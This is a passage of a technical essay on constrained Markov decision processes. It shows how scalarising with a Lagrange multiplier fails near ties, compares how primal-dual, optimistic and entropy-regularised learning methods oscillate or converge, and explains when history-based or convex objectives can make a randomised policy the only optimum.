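| 0.32 | Continue forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.0033 |
| 0.333 | Continue forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.00008 |
| 1/3 | Any policy that always starts | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.334 | Alternate | 1/3 | 0 | 0.00017 |
| 0.34 | Alternate | 1/3 | 0 | 0.0017 |

With a multiplier of 0.32, continuing forever scores 0.34 and alternating scores 0.333, so the machine continues forever and uses twice its budget. At 0.34, continuing forever scores 0.33, so the machine alternates and earns 20% less than it could. Rounding 1/3 to 0.333 also makes the machine use twice its budget, and adding decimals doesn't help, because any finite number of them leaves an error. Even the double-precision number closest to 1/3 is slightly too low.

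The violation therefore does not shrink with the error in the multiplier, although the policy's lead over the constrained optimum in scalarised value does. That lead is the error times the difference between the policy's cost and the budget. At a multiplier of 0.333, the constrained optimum is worse by less than one part in a thousand, so a designer who checks only the scalarised value would conclude that the agent is nearly perfect.

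An explicit formula shows why no multiplier selects a probability in between. If the machine always starts and continues with probability q, its scalarised return is (1 − λq)/(3 − q), and the derivative with respect to q is

(1 − 3λ)/(3 − q)².

As q goes from 0 to 1, the return increases throughout if λ < 1/3, decreases throughout if λ > 1/3, and stays constant if λ = 1/3.

With two limits, both Lagrange multipliers must be exact. In the version of the machine that must also wait at least 1/6 of the time, the designer subtracts λ₁ from the reward for *continue* and adds λ₂ to the reward for *wait*, and both must equal 1/3. All three deterministic behaviours then tie. If both multipliers are 0.34 instead, waiting forever scores 0.34, alternating scores 0.333 and continuing forever scores 0.33. The machine waits forever and earns none of the original reward, although the constrained optimum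 earns 13/36.

### A small change in the reward

A designer might compute the multiplier exactly and still be wrong about the reward. Suppose a step in which the machine continues turns out to earn ρ instead of 1, while a pause still earns 1. Using the formula u = (1 + c − w)/3 for the time in Work, every policy earns

1/3 − w/3 + (ρ − 2/3)c,

where w and c are the frequencies of *wait* and *continue*. If ρ is above 2/3, the best choice within a budget of 1/4 is w = 0 and c = 1/4, whatever the exact value of ρ. The constrained optimum still continues with probability 0.6. The right multiplier, on the other hand, is ρ − 2/3, which moves one for one with the reward.

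| Reward for *continue* | Constrained optimum | Right multiplier | Behaviour if the multiplier stays at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Alternate | 0 | Alternate |
| 0.9 | Continue with probability 0.6 | 0.233 | Alternate |
| 1 | Continue with probability 0.6 | 0.333 | Tie |
| 1.1 | Continue with probability 0.6 | 0.433 | Continue forever |
| 2 | Continue with probability 0.6 | 1.333 | Continue forever |

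A 10% rise in one reward leaves the right policy untouched, but makes the old multiplier select a policy that spends twice the budget.

The threshold of 2/3 comes from comparing the two actions in Work. Without the factor 1 − γ, a machine that always alternates has value 4/3 in Work and 2/3 in Rest. Pausing is worth 1 + (2/3)/2 = 4/3, and continuing once before alternating is worth ρ + (4/3)/2 = ρ + 2/3, so the two are equal when ρ = 2/3. Below that, continuing isn't worthwhile even with a multiplier of zero, so the machine alternates and the budget has no effect. Above it, the multiplier must lower the net reward of *continue* to exactly 2/3.

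### What sensitivity analysis establishes

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how solutions respond to changes in the data, explains this contrast. In a linear program, the optimal value changes continuously when the coefficients of the objective change, but the optimal solution may jump. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*. Moving one parameter from −7.1 to −7 raises the minimum cost only from −0.1 to 0, but the optimal solution goes from the single point (3, 1) to the whole edge between (3, 1) and (0, 0), so the smallest optimal value of the first variable drops from 3 to 0. When the limits change, they find that the multipliers can jump instead of the solution. For example, as the machine's budget rises through 1/2, the optimal policy changes gradually to continuing forever and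 stays there, while the multiplier drops from 1/3 to 0.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that any policy that uses no actions beyond those of an optimal policy is itself optimal when the limits are changed to equal its own costs. They prove this by checking the standard optimality conditions of a linear program. The limits enter these conditions only through the requirement that the costs match them, so the original policy's multipliers still work.

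With one limit, this gives a range of budgets for which only the probability in a single state has to change. The machine continues with probability 0.27 when the budget is 0.1, 0.6 when it is 0.25, and 0.86 when it is 0.4. The multiplier is 1/3 in all three cases, so an agent that receives only the scalarised reward cannot tell which budget the designer intended.

The condition on actions is needed because a policy that uses a new action may not be optimal for its own cost, however close it is to the optimum. For example, if the machine occasionally waits, another policy earns more at the same cost.

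*Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) uses sensitivity to the budget to analyse policies that settle on a fixed deterministic rule after finitely many steps. The machine with memory follows such a policy. Its single *continue* uses up the whole budget, leaving a budget of 0. Because 0 is a kink, the machine can alternate from then on.

The start distribution also affects the policy and the multiplier differently. If the machine starts in Work with probability σ, the best reward is 5/12 + σ/3 and the optimal continuation probability is 3/(5 + 4σ), but the multiplier remains 1/3. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) derives bounds on how the optimal value changes with the start distribution, because solving the problem again for every new distribution takes a lot of computation.

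Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, study small changes in the transition probabilities, the costs and the discount factor, partly because adaptive policies have to act on estimates of these quantities. Suppose that *start* fails one time in ten and leaves the machine in Rest. The time in Work becomes (0.9 + c − 0.9w)/2.9, and the right multiplier rises from 0.333 to 1/2.9, or about 0.345. A designer who didn't know about the fault could have fixed either the policy or the multiplier in advance:

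| What the designer keeps | Behaviour | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new optimum, for comparison | Continue with probability 0.63 | 0.397 | 0.250 |
| The old policy | Continue with probability 0.6 | 0.391 | 0.235 |
| The old multiplier | Continue forever | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The old policy is 1.3% worse than the new optimum and stays within the budget. A different fault could have put it over budget, but only slightly, because cost depends continuously on the policy, as Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove. On the original machine, continuing with probability 0.61 instead of 0.6 gives a cost of 0.255, which is 2% over budget. The old multiplier, by contrast, leads to almost twice the permitted cost.

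Istace and colleagues show that continuity returns if we consider all solutions within a small tolerance of the optimum, not only exact optima. They argue that this is natural because measurement errors and limited solver precision blur small differences anyway. But this kind of continuity does not help keep a policy within a budget. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a multiplier of 0.34, the machine's near-optimal policies have costs of up to 0.15. As the multiplier falls towards 1/3, this maximum rises smoothly until it reaches 1/2 at about 0.335, and then stays there. The set of near-optimal policies does not jump at 1/3 because it already includes continuing forever.

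## What learning algorithms do near the tie

A designer who can't compute the optimal multiplier exactly can let a program adjust it while the agent learns. *Primal-dual methods*, a popular family of algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, do this. They keep a current policy (the primal variable) and a current multiplier (the dual variable), and repeat three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the scalarised reward for the current multiplier.
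2. Estimate the policy's cost.
3. Raise the multiplier if the cost is over the budget, and lower it if the cost is under.

The new multiplier is max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − b)), where the step size η sets how strongly the multiplier reacts.

### Why the policy swings

Suppose the Rest/Work machine has a budget of 1/4 and finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. The multiplier starts at 0 and the step size η is 0.1. At first the machine continues forever, which costs 1/4 more than the budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.025 each round. After 14 rounds it is 0.35, above the tie at 1/3, so the machine alternates. Its cost is then 1/4 below the budget, so the multiplier falls to 0.325 and the machine goes back to continuing forever. From then on it switches between the two policies every round. A smaller step size makes the multiplier vary less, but the policy still jumps between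 the same two extremes, because one of them is optimal at any multiplier other than exactly 1/3.

The average over all rounds behaves much better. As long as the multiplier doesn't hit 0, each round changes it by η times that round's excess cost. The total excess is therefore the total change in the multiplier divided by η, which for the machine is never more than 0.35/0.1 = 3.5. Over K rounds the average excess is at most 3.5/K, and this goes to zero. In the long run the machine spends half of its rounds on each extreme, so the average of its occupancy measures approaches the midpoint between them, which is the constrained optimum. With a budget of 1/10, the multiplier would rise by 0.04 in a round of continuing and fall by 0.01 in a round of alternating. The machine would then continue forever in one round out of five, which again matches the optimum. (As before, one has to average the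 occupancy measures, not the action probabilities.)

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best multiplier for a fixed policy also jumps, from 0 to as large as possible, when the cost passes the budget. At the saddle point the cost equals the budget and every multiplier is equally good, so nothing pulls the policy or the multiplier back when it drifts.

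### Average-iterate and last-iterate convergence

An *iterate* is the policy and multiplier that a method holds after a given round. Moskovitz and colleagues define *average-iterate convergence* as the average of all iterates so far approaching a saddle point, and *last-iterate convergence* as the current iterate approaching one. Standard results from game theory guarantee that the average converges if each side uses a *no-regret* rule, one that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. These results do not cover the last iterate.

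A designer could deploy the average by storing every policy and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and meets the budget only on average across draws. For the machine, about half of the stored policies use twice the budget.

Averages also make an algorithm look safer than it is during learning. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of measure. One adds up signed errors, so an overly cautious round cancels an unsafe one, while the "strong" kind adds up only the violations. After 1,000 rounds, the switching machine's total violation is 3.5 by the signed measure and about 127 by the strong one. The signed total stays bounded, while the strong total grows by 1/4 every other round.

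Averaging over repeated runs can also hide oscillation. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve averaged over several random seeds looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### Which variable should move slowly

Many methods try to control the swings by updating either the policy or the multiplier much more slowly than the other. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates both versions on a problem with one state and two actions. The first action has a reward of −1 and the second 0, but the agent must take the first with probability x ≥ 1/2. The optimal multiplier is 1. The scalarised reward is highest at x = 0 when the multiplier is below 1 and at x = 1 when it is above.

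When x changes by steps of size 1/k in round k and the multiplier by larger steps of size 1/√k, x settles at 1/2 but the multiplier does not converge. With the step sizes swapped, the multiplier settles at 1 and x keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

If the policy changes slowly, the multiplier has time to respond to each policy. It grows while the policy breaks the constraint and shrinks while the policy is strictly within the limit, which pushes the policy towards the limit from both sides. If the multiplier changes slowly, the policy has time to reach its best response to each multiplier, which is an extreme. Szepesvári remarks that nearly all papers on constrained problems with two timescales had made the multiplier slow. The working version still oscillates and converges slowly, which he finds worrying for such a simple, noise-free problem, and he says he has not seen a complete analysis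 of it.

Updating the multiplier slowly is still the textbook approach. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, which they credit with proving that the multiplier converges to its optimal value. They also repeat the scalarisation fallacy by saying that solving the scalarised problem with that value is equivalent to solving the constrained one.

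### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the swings and use them. They ran multiplier updates for 1,000 rollouts (runs of 10 steps each) on their monitoring problem, in which the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the regions R₁ and R₂. While the multiplier for R₁ was below 1, the agent always left R₁ at once. When the multiplier passed 1, at rollout 989, the agent began staying there all the time. No single policy gave R₁ exactly the third of the time that the optimum requires, but the average over all rollouts did.

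One remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random and learns one policy that takes both as input. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent only has to find a best response to each multiplier. During deployment, the multiplier keeps changing according to the time the agent spends in each region, and the agent's behaviour switches with it.

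If the multiplier starts at 0 and is never clipped there, it equals a constant times the total shortfall so far. A policy that depends on it therefore has memory, like the machine that continues once and then always pauses. This is consistent with the theorem about scalar rewards, because the set of states has changed. But the multiplier must keep changing after training, because if it were fixed, the agent would settle on an extreme again.

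Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run frequencies meet every requirement with probability one, which is stronger than meeting them in expectation. They also prove that its expected reward falls below the optimum by at most a term proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy meets all requirements with room to spare, and that each rollout gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run frequencies. They also tested a larger version, in which an agent on a 10 × 10 square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test doesn't show how much reward the method gives up.

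A standard primal-dual method, which improves the policy gradually instead of learning all the best responses beforehand, showed the same switching on the small problem over 400,000 rollouts. The multiplier for R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary violations were larger.

### Optimistic updates

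Other methods aim to stop the swings, so that the final policy is itself the constrained optimum. To see what causes them, let the machine always start, and let θ be the weight on continuing forever in its mixture with alternating. Its Lagrangian is

L = 5/12 − ½(θ − ½)(λ − ⅓).

Let x = θ − ½ and y = λ − ⅓. The policy update changes x to reduce xy, and the multiplier update changes y to increase it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, the new values are x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x. The squared distance from the saddle point, x² + y², grows by 1% each round, so the pair spirals outwards until it hits the limits of θ or λ.

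The *optimistic* update in ReLOAD, Moskovitz and colleagues' method, replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In effect, this extrapolates the other variable's movement. On the same game, x changes by −0.1(2y − y′), where y′ is the previous value of y, and y changes correspondingly. After the first few rounds, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per round. Both variables need the optimistic update. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that, in some games, the pair never settles if only one variable uses it.

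They tested this in 2023 on problems of increasing size:

- **Two states.** One action earns 1, and the agent may take it at most half of the time. With a table of probabilities, ReLOAD settled while the standard method swung, although the standard method's average was right. With a neural network, even the average failed, because averaging a network's parameters doesn't average its behaviour.
- **Catch.** A paddle must catch falling balls but may spend little time on the left side of the screen. The standard method either lingered on the left or ignored the balls that fell there. ReLOAD learned to stay on the right until the last moment.
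- **Five simulated robot tasks** with limits on height, speed or torque, chosen because standard methods oscillate on them. Over 8 random seeds, ReLOAD had the highest average score at the end of training. In the walking task, it learned a kneeling walk that kept below the height limit.

One baseline in the robot tasks kept the multiplier fixed. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated its optimal value by averaging the final multipliers of the standard agents, then trained on the resulting scalarised reward. This baseline did worse than ReLOAD, as the theory predicts. The comparison doesn't show whether the tie itself or an error in the estimate was to blame, but near a tie even a tiny error is enough to make an agent do worse.

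Their score was the task reward minus a multiplier times any cost above the limit. With a multiplier of 1/3, this kind of score on the machine is 1/3 for alternating and 5/12 for both the constrained optimum and continuing forever, because the penalty for continuing forever exactly offsets its extra reward. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a policy keeps within its limit. The individual training curves are better evidence because they show the swings directly.

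Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the limits in the common Real-World RL benchmark suite were so extreme that oscillation did not appear. Results on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence about problems with intermediate limits.

### How the path selects the policy

As ReLOAD's multiplier converges, the reward the agent maximises becomes almost fixed. ReLOAD still ends at a randomised policy, even though a fixed reward can't make such a policy the only optimal one.

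For the machine, each round raises the continuation probability if the multiplier is below 1/3 and lowers it if the multiplier is above 1/3. These changes shrink as the multiplier approaches 1/3, and the final probability is their accumulated effect. Both variables can stay constant only at a probability of 0.6, because at any other value the cost differs from the budget, which moves the multiplier and changes the probability again.

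So the path of the two variables determines the policy, and the budget affects the policy through changes in the multiplier. Training a new agent on the final reward alone would lose this information.

### Regularised methods and their bias

Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian, τ times the *entropy* of the policy (a measure of its randomness) and τλ²/2. The entropy term leaves only one best policy for each multiplier λ, and the squared term leaves only one best multiplier for each policy. The new problem therefore has a single saddle point, and their method, RPG-PD, approaches a small neighbourhood of it. RPG-PD needs about 1/ε⁶ updates to bring both the lost reward and the constraint violation below ε, so halving ε takes at least 64 times as many.

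The saddle point of the new problem differs slightly from the constrained optimum. Suppose an agent decides once whether to take an action with reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 1/4. The optimal multiplier is 1. The squared term sets the multiplier to the excess cost divided by τ, so the multiplier can be near 1 only if the policy exceeds the budget by about τ. The agent takes the action with probability 0.334 when τ = 0.08 and 0.26 when τ = 0.01, instead of 0.25. Ding and colleagues show that a slightly stricter budget can remove the violation.

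The optimistic method, OPG-PD, avoids this bias and needs only about log²(1/ε) updates. But the proof assumes that the process can start in every state, which excludes the Rest/Work machine, and the constants depend on the problem. In a small experiment in 2023, OPG-PD hardly oscillated and earned the most reward. RPG-PD oscillated early on, then settled and earned slightly less. An older primal-dual method without regularisation kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint.

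Lu and colleagues use the entropy term to make the dual function smooth. Its slope is the difference between the budget and the cost of the single best policy, so if the multiplier is positive at the function's lowest point, that policy's cost equals the budget. If entropy is the only regulariser, the bias it introduces affects only the reward. After learning the multiplier, their general algorithm uses it to train a fresh policy. Because the agent maximises entropy as well as the scalarised reward, this policy doesn't depend on the path the multiplier took during learning.

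In October 2026, they compared the known guarantees for the last iterate. The rates below count policy updates and leave out logarithmic factors:

| Method | Updates for error ε | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | 1/ε⁶ | Proved for a single constraint |
| Single loop (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε³·⁵ | Needs a good initial policy |
| Nested loops (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε² | Must nearly solve an MDP for every change in the multiplier |

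Lu and colleagues' methods don't require every state to be a possible starting state. They say that RPG-PD does require this, whereas Ding and colleagues say that it doesn't. Lu and colleagues also extend their result to policies that depend on a fixed list of features, provided the features approximate the values well. These guarantees don't cover deep neural networks, which most applied work uses.

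### Lagrangian methods in practice

Engineers had seen these oscillations long before the guarantees existed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the usual multiplier update as *integral control*, in which the multiplier reflects the accumulated excess cost. The multiplier stays high until enough rounds below the cost limit have cancelled that excess, so the policy overshoots. The paper damps the oscillation by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as in the PID controllers that regulate industrial machinery.

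*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised challenge for methods with a single multiplier, and adds a quadratic penalty to reduce it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the PID update as a special case of a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

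Spoor and colleagues ran the most systematic recent comparison, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the resulting returns against costs. The best multiplier varied greatly between tasks. They then compared a fixed multiplier, tuned for each cost limit, with the usual gradient update and the PID update. These are some of their results, averaged over 10 seeds, as return with cost in brackets:

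| Task and cost limit | Tuned fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Push, 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

No method was consistently best. In the eight navigation comparisons (four tasks with two limits each), the tuned multiplier kept the average cost within the limit four times, the gradient update five times and PID four times. Tuning was coarse, since neighbouring multipliers differed by about 21%.

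These results don't show directly how often ties occur in such tasks. Ties occur where the curve of returns against costs is straight. Spoor and colleagues found that the curve's shape varied between tasks and along a single curve, which is why they recommend testing several cost limits. But they averaged over the last 5% of training as well as over seeds, so a policy that was still oscillating could look settled.

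### Regret during learning

When the agent doesn't know the transitions, theorists measure an algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the constrained optimum, and by its total constraint violation while it learns. Changing multipliers make regret harder to bound. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) explain in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that each new multiplier changes the reward, and so the estimated value of every state, and that these changes add to the error.

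One approach adds the running total of violations to the state and keeps the reward function fixed. At each step, the agent receives its original reward minus the increase in a penalty that depends on the running total. The penalty is zero while the running total is at or below zero, and above zero it grows quadratically at first and then linearly. Over all the steps, the increases add up to the final penalty, so the agent's total reward is the original total minus that penalty.

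For long-run average problems with finitely many states, both regret and violation then grow in proportion to √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Yu and colleagues say theirs is the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve this without stronger assumptions on the transitions. A recent efficient method had reached T^(2/3), which for a million steps is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. But their measure of violation is a signed sum, so cautious steps can still offset unsafe ones.

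*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) addresses strong violation, the stricter measure, in which staying under budget in one episode does not offset exceeding it in another. Its method combines regularised updates with a safety margin that tightens the budget and shrinks as learning goes on. The strong violation then stays nearly constant, and the last policy converges.

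## Objectives that can make a randomised policy the only optimum

The learning methods that settle on the right randomised policy add something to a fixed reward, such as a multiplier that keeps changing or an entropy term. A designer might hope to get the same result from a richer reward, such as one that depends on the agent's past.

### Rewards that depend on the history

A *history-based reward* assigns a number to each action based on everything that happened before it. The agent still maximises an expected sum, and this alone prevents a randomised policy from being the only optimum.

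Suppose a policy reaches some history h with positive probability and randomises after it. For each action a that it uses there, define a new policy that always takes a after h and otherwise behaves like the original. A history can occur only once in a run, so the original policy's return is the average of the new policies' returns, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. If the original is optimal, none of the new policies can have a higher return, so they all have the same return as the original, and the original isn't the only optimum.

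*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same split for problems in which cost limits apply after every history. The paper argues that a randomised policy meets such limits only if all the policies it is split into do, and concludes that some optimal policy is deterministic. This argument does not carry over to a budget on the average cost over runs, because a policy that stays below the budget can offset one that exceeds it.

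Memory does change what a deterministic policy can achieve. The machine with memory that continues only once, for example, is a constrained optimum, and a simple history-based reward singles it out. Let each step in Work earn 1, let the first *continue* be free, and charge 1 for every later one. If c₁ is the discounted frequency of the first *continue* and c₂ that of all later ones, the formula u = (1 + c − w)/3 gives a return of

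(1 + c₁ − w)/3 − (2/3)c₂.

The first *continue* can happen no earlier than step 1, so c₁ is at most 1/4. The return is therefore highest only if the machine continues at step 1, never continues again and never waits. Any charge above 1/3 has the same effect. So the violation result can fail for history-based rewards, although the uniqueness result still holds.

Even with memory, a deterministic policy can't always be a constrained optimum. With a budget of 1/5, a constrained optimum must always start and have a *continue* frequency of exactly 1/5. A deterministic policy has to build this frequency from the weights of single steps, which are 1/4 for step 1, 1/8 for step 2, 1/16 for step 3 and so on. The only sum that works is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 + 1/256 + …, which requires continuing at step 2 but not at step 1. But a machine that pauses at step 1 is in Rest at step 2, so it can't continue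 then. No deterministic policy is a constrained optimum here, so the averaging argument applies again. Any history-based reward that makes a constrained optimum optimal also makes some over-budget deterministic policy with memory optimal.

### The independence axiom

The independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. Suppose that A is at least as good as B, and let M be a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A is equivalent to a lottery that gives A with probability p and A otherwise. This lottery differs from M only in its second part, where it gives A instead of B, so by independence A is at least as good as M. A mixture is therefore never strictly better than its best component, and strictly preferring a randomised policy to every deterministic one violates the axiom.

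The constrained preference in the Rest/Work example violates independence. With a budget of 1/4, alternating ranks above continuing forever because continuing forever exceeds the budget. Independence then requires alternating to rank at least as high as a fair coin toss between the two. But the coin toss meets the budget and earns 5/12, while alternating earns 1/3, so the coin toss ranks above both policies.

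The preference also breaks a second axiom, *continuity*. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, continuity requires some lottery between A and C that is exactly as good as B. Let A be the constrained optimum, B alternating and C continuing forever. Any lottery that gives C with positive probability has a cost above 1/4 and so ranks below B, while A for certain ranks above B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with their four two-step histories. The printed version treats RR as breaking the constraint, although RR has a second reward of 1, but the argument works with LL instead.

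### What Bowling and colleagues require of a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, and ask when a reward can reproduce that ranking. They start from the four axioms of expected utility theory, which require the ranking to compare any two options (*completeness*), contain no cycles (*transitivity*), and satisfy independence and continuity. These axioms guarantee a utility function on histories whose expected value gives the ranking. The reward for a step can then be defined as the change in utility from that step, so it can depend on the whole history.

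A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Roughly, putting the same step t before two futures must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. Preferences contain no magnitudes, so Bowling and colleagues state the axiom using lotteries. For γ(t) = 1, it requires indifference between a fair coin toss that gives "t, then A" or B and one that gives "t, then B" or A. For other values of γ(t), the coin is biased.

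By their theorem, a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that the utility of "t, then h" is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(h) is the utility of h. The reward is unique up to a positive factor, and an efficient algorithm can construct it from the ranking. The same holds if the ranking belongs to a designer who observes more than the agent does.

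The right remedy depends partly on which axiom fails. According to Bowling and colleagues, the example of Abel and colleagues, in which an agent should take a different action in each of two states, breaks the fifth axiom, and enlarging the state suitably resolves it. They say the same of a problem that penalises variance. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If both first rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total reward with mean 3/2 and variance 1/4. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1. The second policy is better when the penalty per unit of variance exceeds 2, and an agent that can remember the first reward can follow it.

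A variance penalty also breaks independence, but it never favours randomising, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average variance of its components. To make a randomised policy the only optimum, an objective has to break independence in the other direction, by assigning some mixture a higher value than any of its components.

### An entropy bonus

An objective is *strictly concave* if any mixture of two different occupancy measures has a higher value than the weighted average of their values. Such an objective can't have two optima, because their midpoint would have a higher value than either. The optimum can be a vertex or lie inside an edge or a larger face. Expected return is concave but not strictly concave, because the value of a mixture equals the weighted average.

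The standard example is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in state i is −Σ π(a | i) log π(a | i), summed over the actions, with natural logarithms here. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the bonus as a well-known variation on the classic MDP that makes the problem smoother and encourages exploration. With a bonus of weight τ, the agent maximises

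Σ x(i, a) [r(i, a) − τ log π(a | i)].

Suppose that a designer wants the agent to follow a randomised policy π* and sets r(i, a) = τ log π*(a | i). The objective becomes

τ Σ x(i, a) log [π*(a | i)/π(a | i)] = −τ Σ x(i) KL(π(· | i) ‖ π*(· | i)),

where the last sum runs over states. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how much a distribution p differs from a distribution q. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two are equal. The objective is therefore at most 0, and a policy reaches 0 only if it agrees with π* in every state it visits. So π* is the only optimal policy.

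We can apply this to the Rest/Work machine by removing the *wait* action, so that the machine has to start whenever it is in Rest. The reward is then 0 for *start*, τ log 0.4 for *pause* and τ log 0.6 for *continue*. With τ = 1, the last two are −0.916 and −0.511.

| Behaviour in Work | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pause | −0.305 | 0 | −0.305 |
| Continue with probability 0.5 | −0.285 | 0.277 | −0.008 |
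| Continue with probability 0.6 | −0.280 | 0.280 | 0 |
| Always continue | −0.255 | 0 | −0.255 |

Without the bonus, the same reward would make continuing forever the only optimum, at twice the budget.

With the bonus, the optimal policy is also no longer extremely sensitive to small errors in the reward. If the designer sets the reward for *continue* 0.05 too high, the machine continues with probability 0.615 instead of 0.6, and its cost is 0.258 instead of 0.25.

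*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the other rewards that have the same optimum. They come from adding any number f(i) to the rewards in state i and subtracting γ times the expected value of f in the next state. With a suitable f, the machine's reward becomes 0 for *start*, 1 for *pause* and 1 − λ for *continue*, where λ is about 1/3 − 0.1τ. This is the scalarised reward with a slightly lower multiplier. Maximising it together with the bonus gives the constrained optimum, which the scalarisation fallacy wrongly assumes the scalarised reward gives on its own.

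### Unused actions, and why the bonus is not a reward

The construction fails if π* never takes some available action, because the reward for that action would be τ log 0, or minus infinity. No finite reward can fix this, because an entropy bonus forces the optimal policy to give every action positive probability, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. If the agent shifts a small probability ε to an unused action, it gains about τε log(1/ε) in entropy bonus and loses reward at most proportional to ε, so the gain is larger when ε is small enough.

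With *wait* restored, the full machine can therefore only come close to its constrained optimum. If the reward is τ log 0.001 (about −6.9τ) for *wait* and τ log 0.999 for *start*, the machine waits once in a thousand visits to Rest, and its time in Work falls by about 0.0002.

A different bonus can reach the optimum exactly. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the agent's best policy remains unique if any other strongly convex differentiable penalty on the policy replaces the entropy term. One such penalty is τ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. If the reward is

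r(i, a) = τ π*(a | i) − (τ/2) Σ π*(a′ | i)²,

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state i, the objective equals −τ/2 times the discounted squared distance between π and π*. For the full machine with τ = 1, this gives −0.5 for *wait*, 0.5 for *start*, 0.14 for *pause* and 0.34 for *continue*. All four numbers are finite, and the only optimal policy always starts and continues with probability 0.6.

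None of this contradicts the uniqueness theorem, because neither bonus is a Markov reward. A Markov reward for *continue* does not depend on the agent's policy, but the entropy bonus for *continue*, −τ log π(continue | Work), does. If the designer fixed the bonus at its value for π* and used it as an ordinary reward, it would be −τ log π*(a | i), which cancels the reward τ log π*(a | i). Every action would then have a total reward of 0, and every policy would be optimal.

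### Convex MDPs

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies *convex MDPs*, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the function is linear. Convex MDPs also include constrained MDPs and the problems of imitating an expert and exploring as evenly as possible.

In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function f of its occupancy measure. In some convex MDPs, no fixed reward on state-action pairs has the same set of optimal policies as f, because every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy and f may have none. One example is the negative entropy of the occupancy measure, which is lowest when the agent spreads its time as evenly as it can.

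They then recast minimising f as a game between an agent that chooses an occupancy measure and an opponent that chooses a linear function that never exceeds f. This works because a convex function equals, at each point, the maximum of all such linear functions. For the agent, a linear function is a reward with its sign reversed, so each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a new reward. If both sides use suitable learning rules, the average of the agent's occupancy measures approaches an optimum of f, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds.

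The machine shows why the reward has to keep changing. Let f be half the squared distance from the constrained optimum x* = (0, 7/12, 1/6, 1/4). If the opponent always responds to the average x̄ of the agent's past occupancy measures, the reward in each round is x* − x̄.

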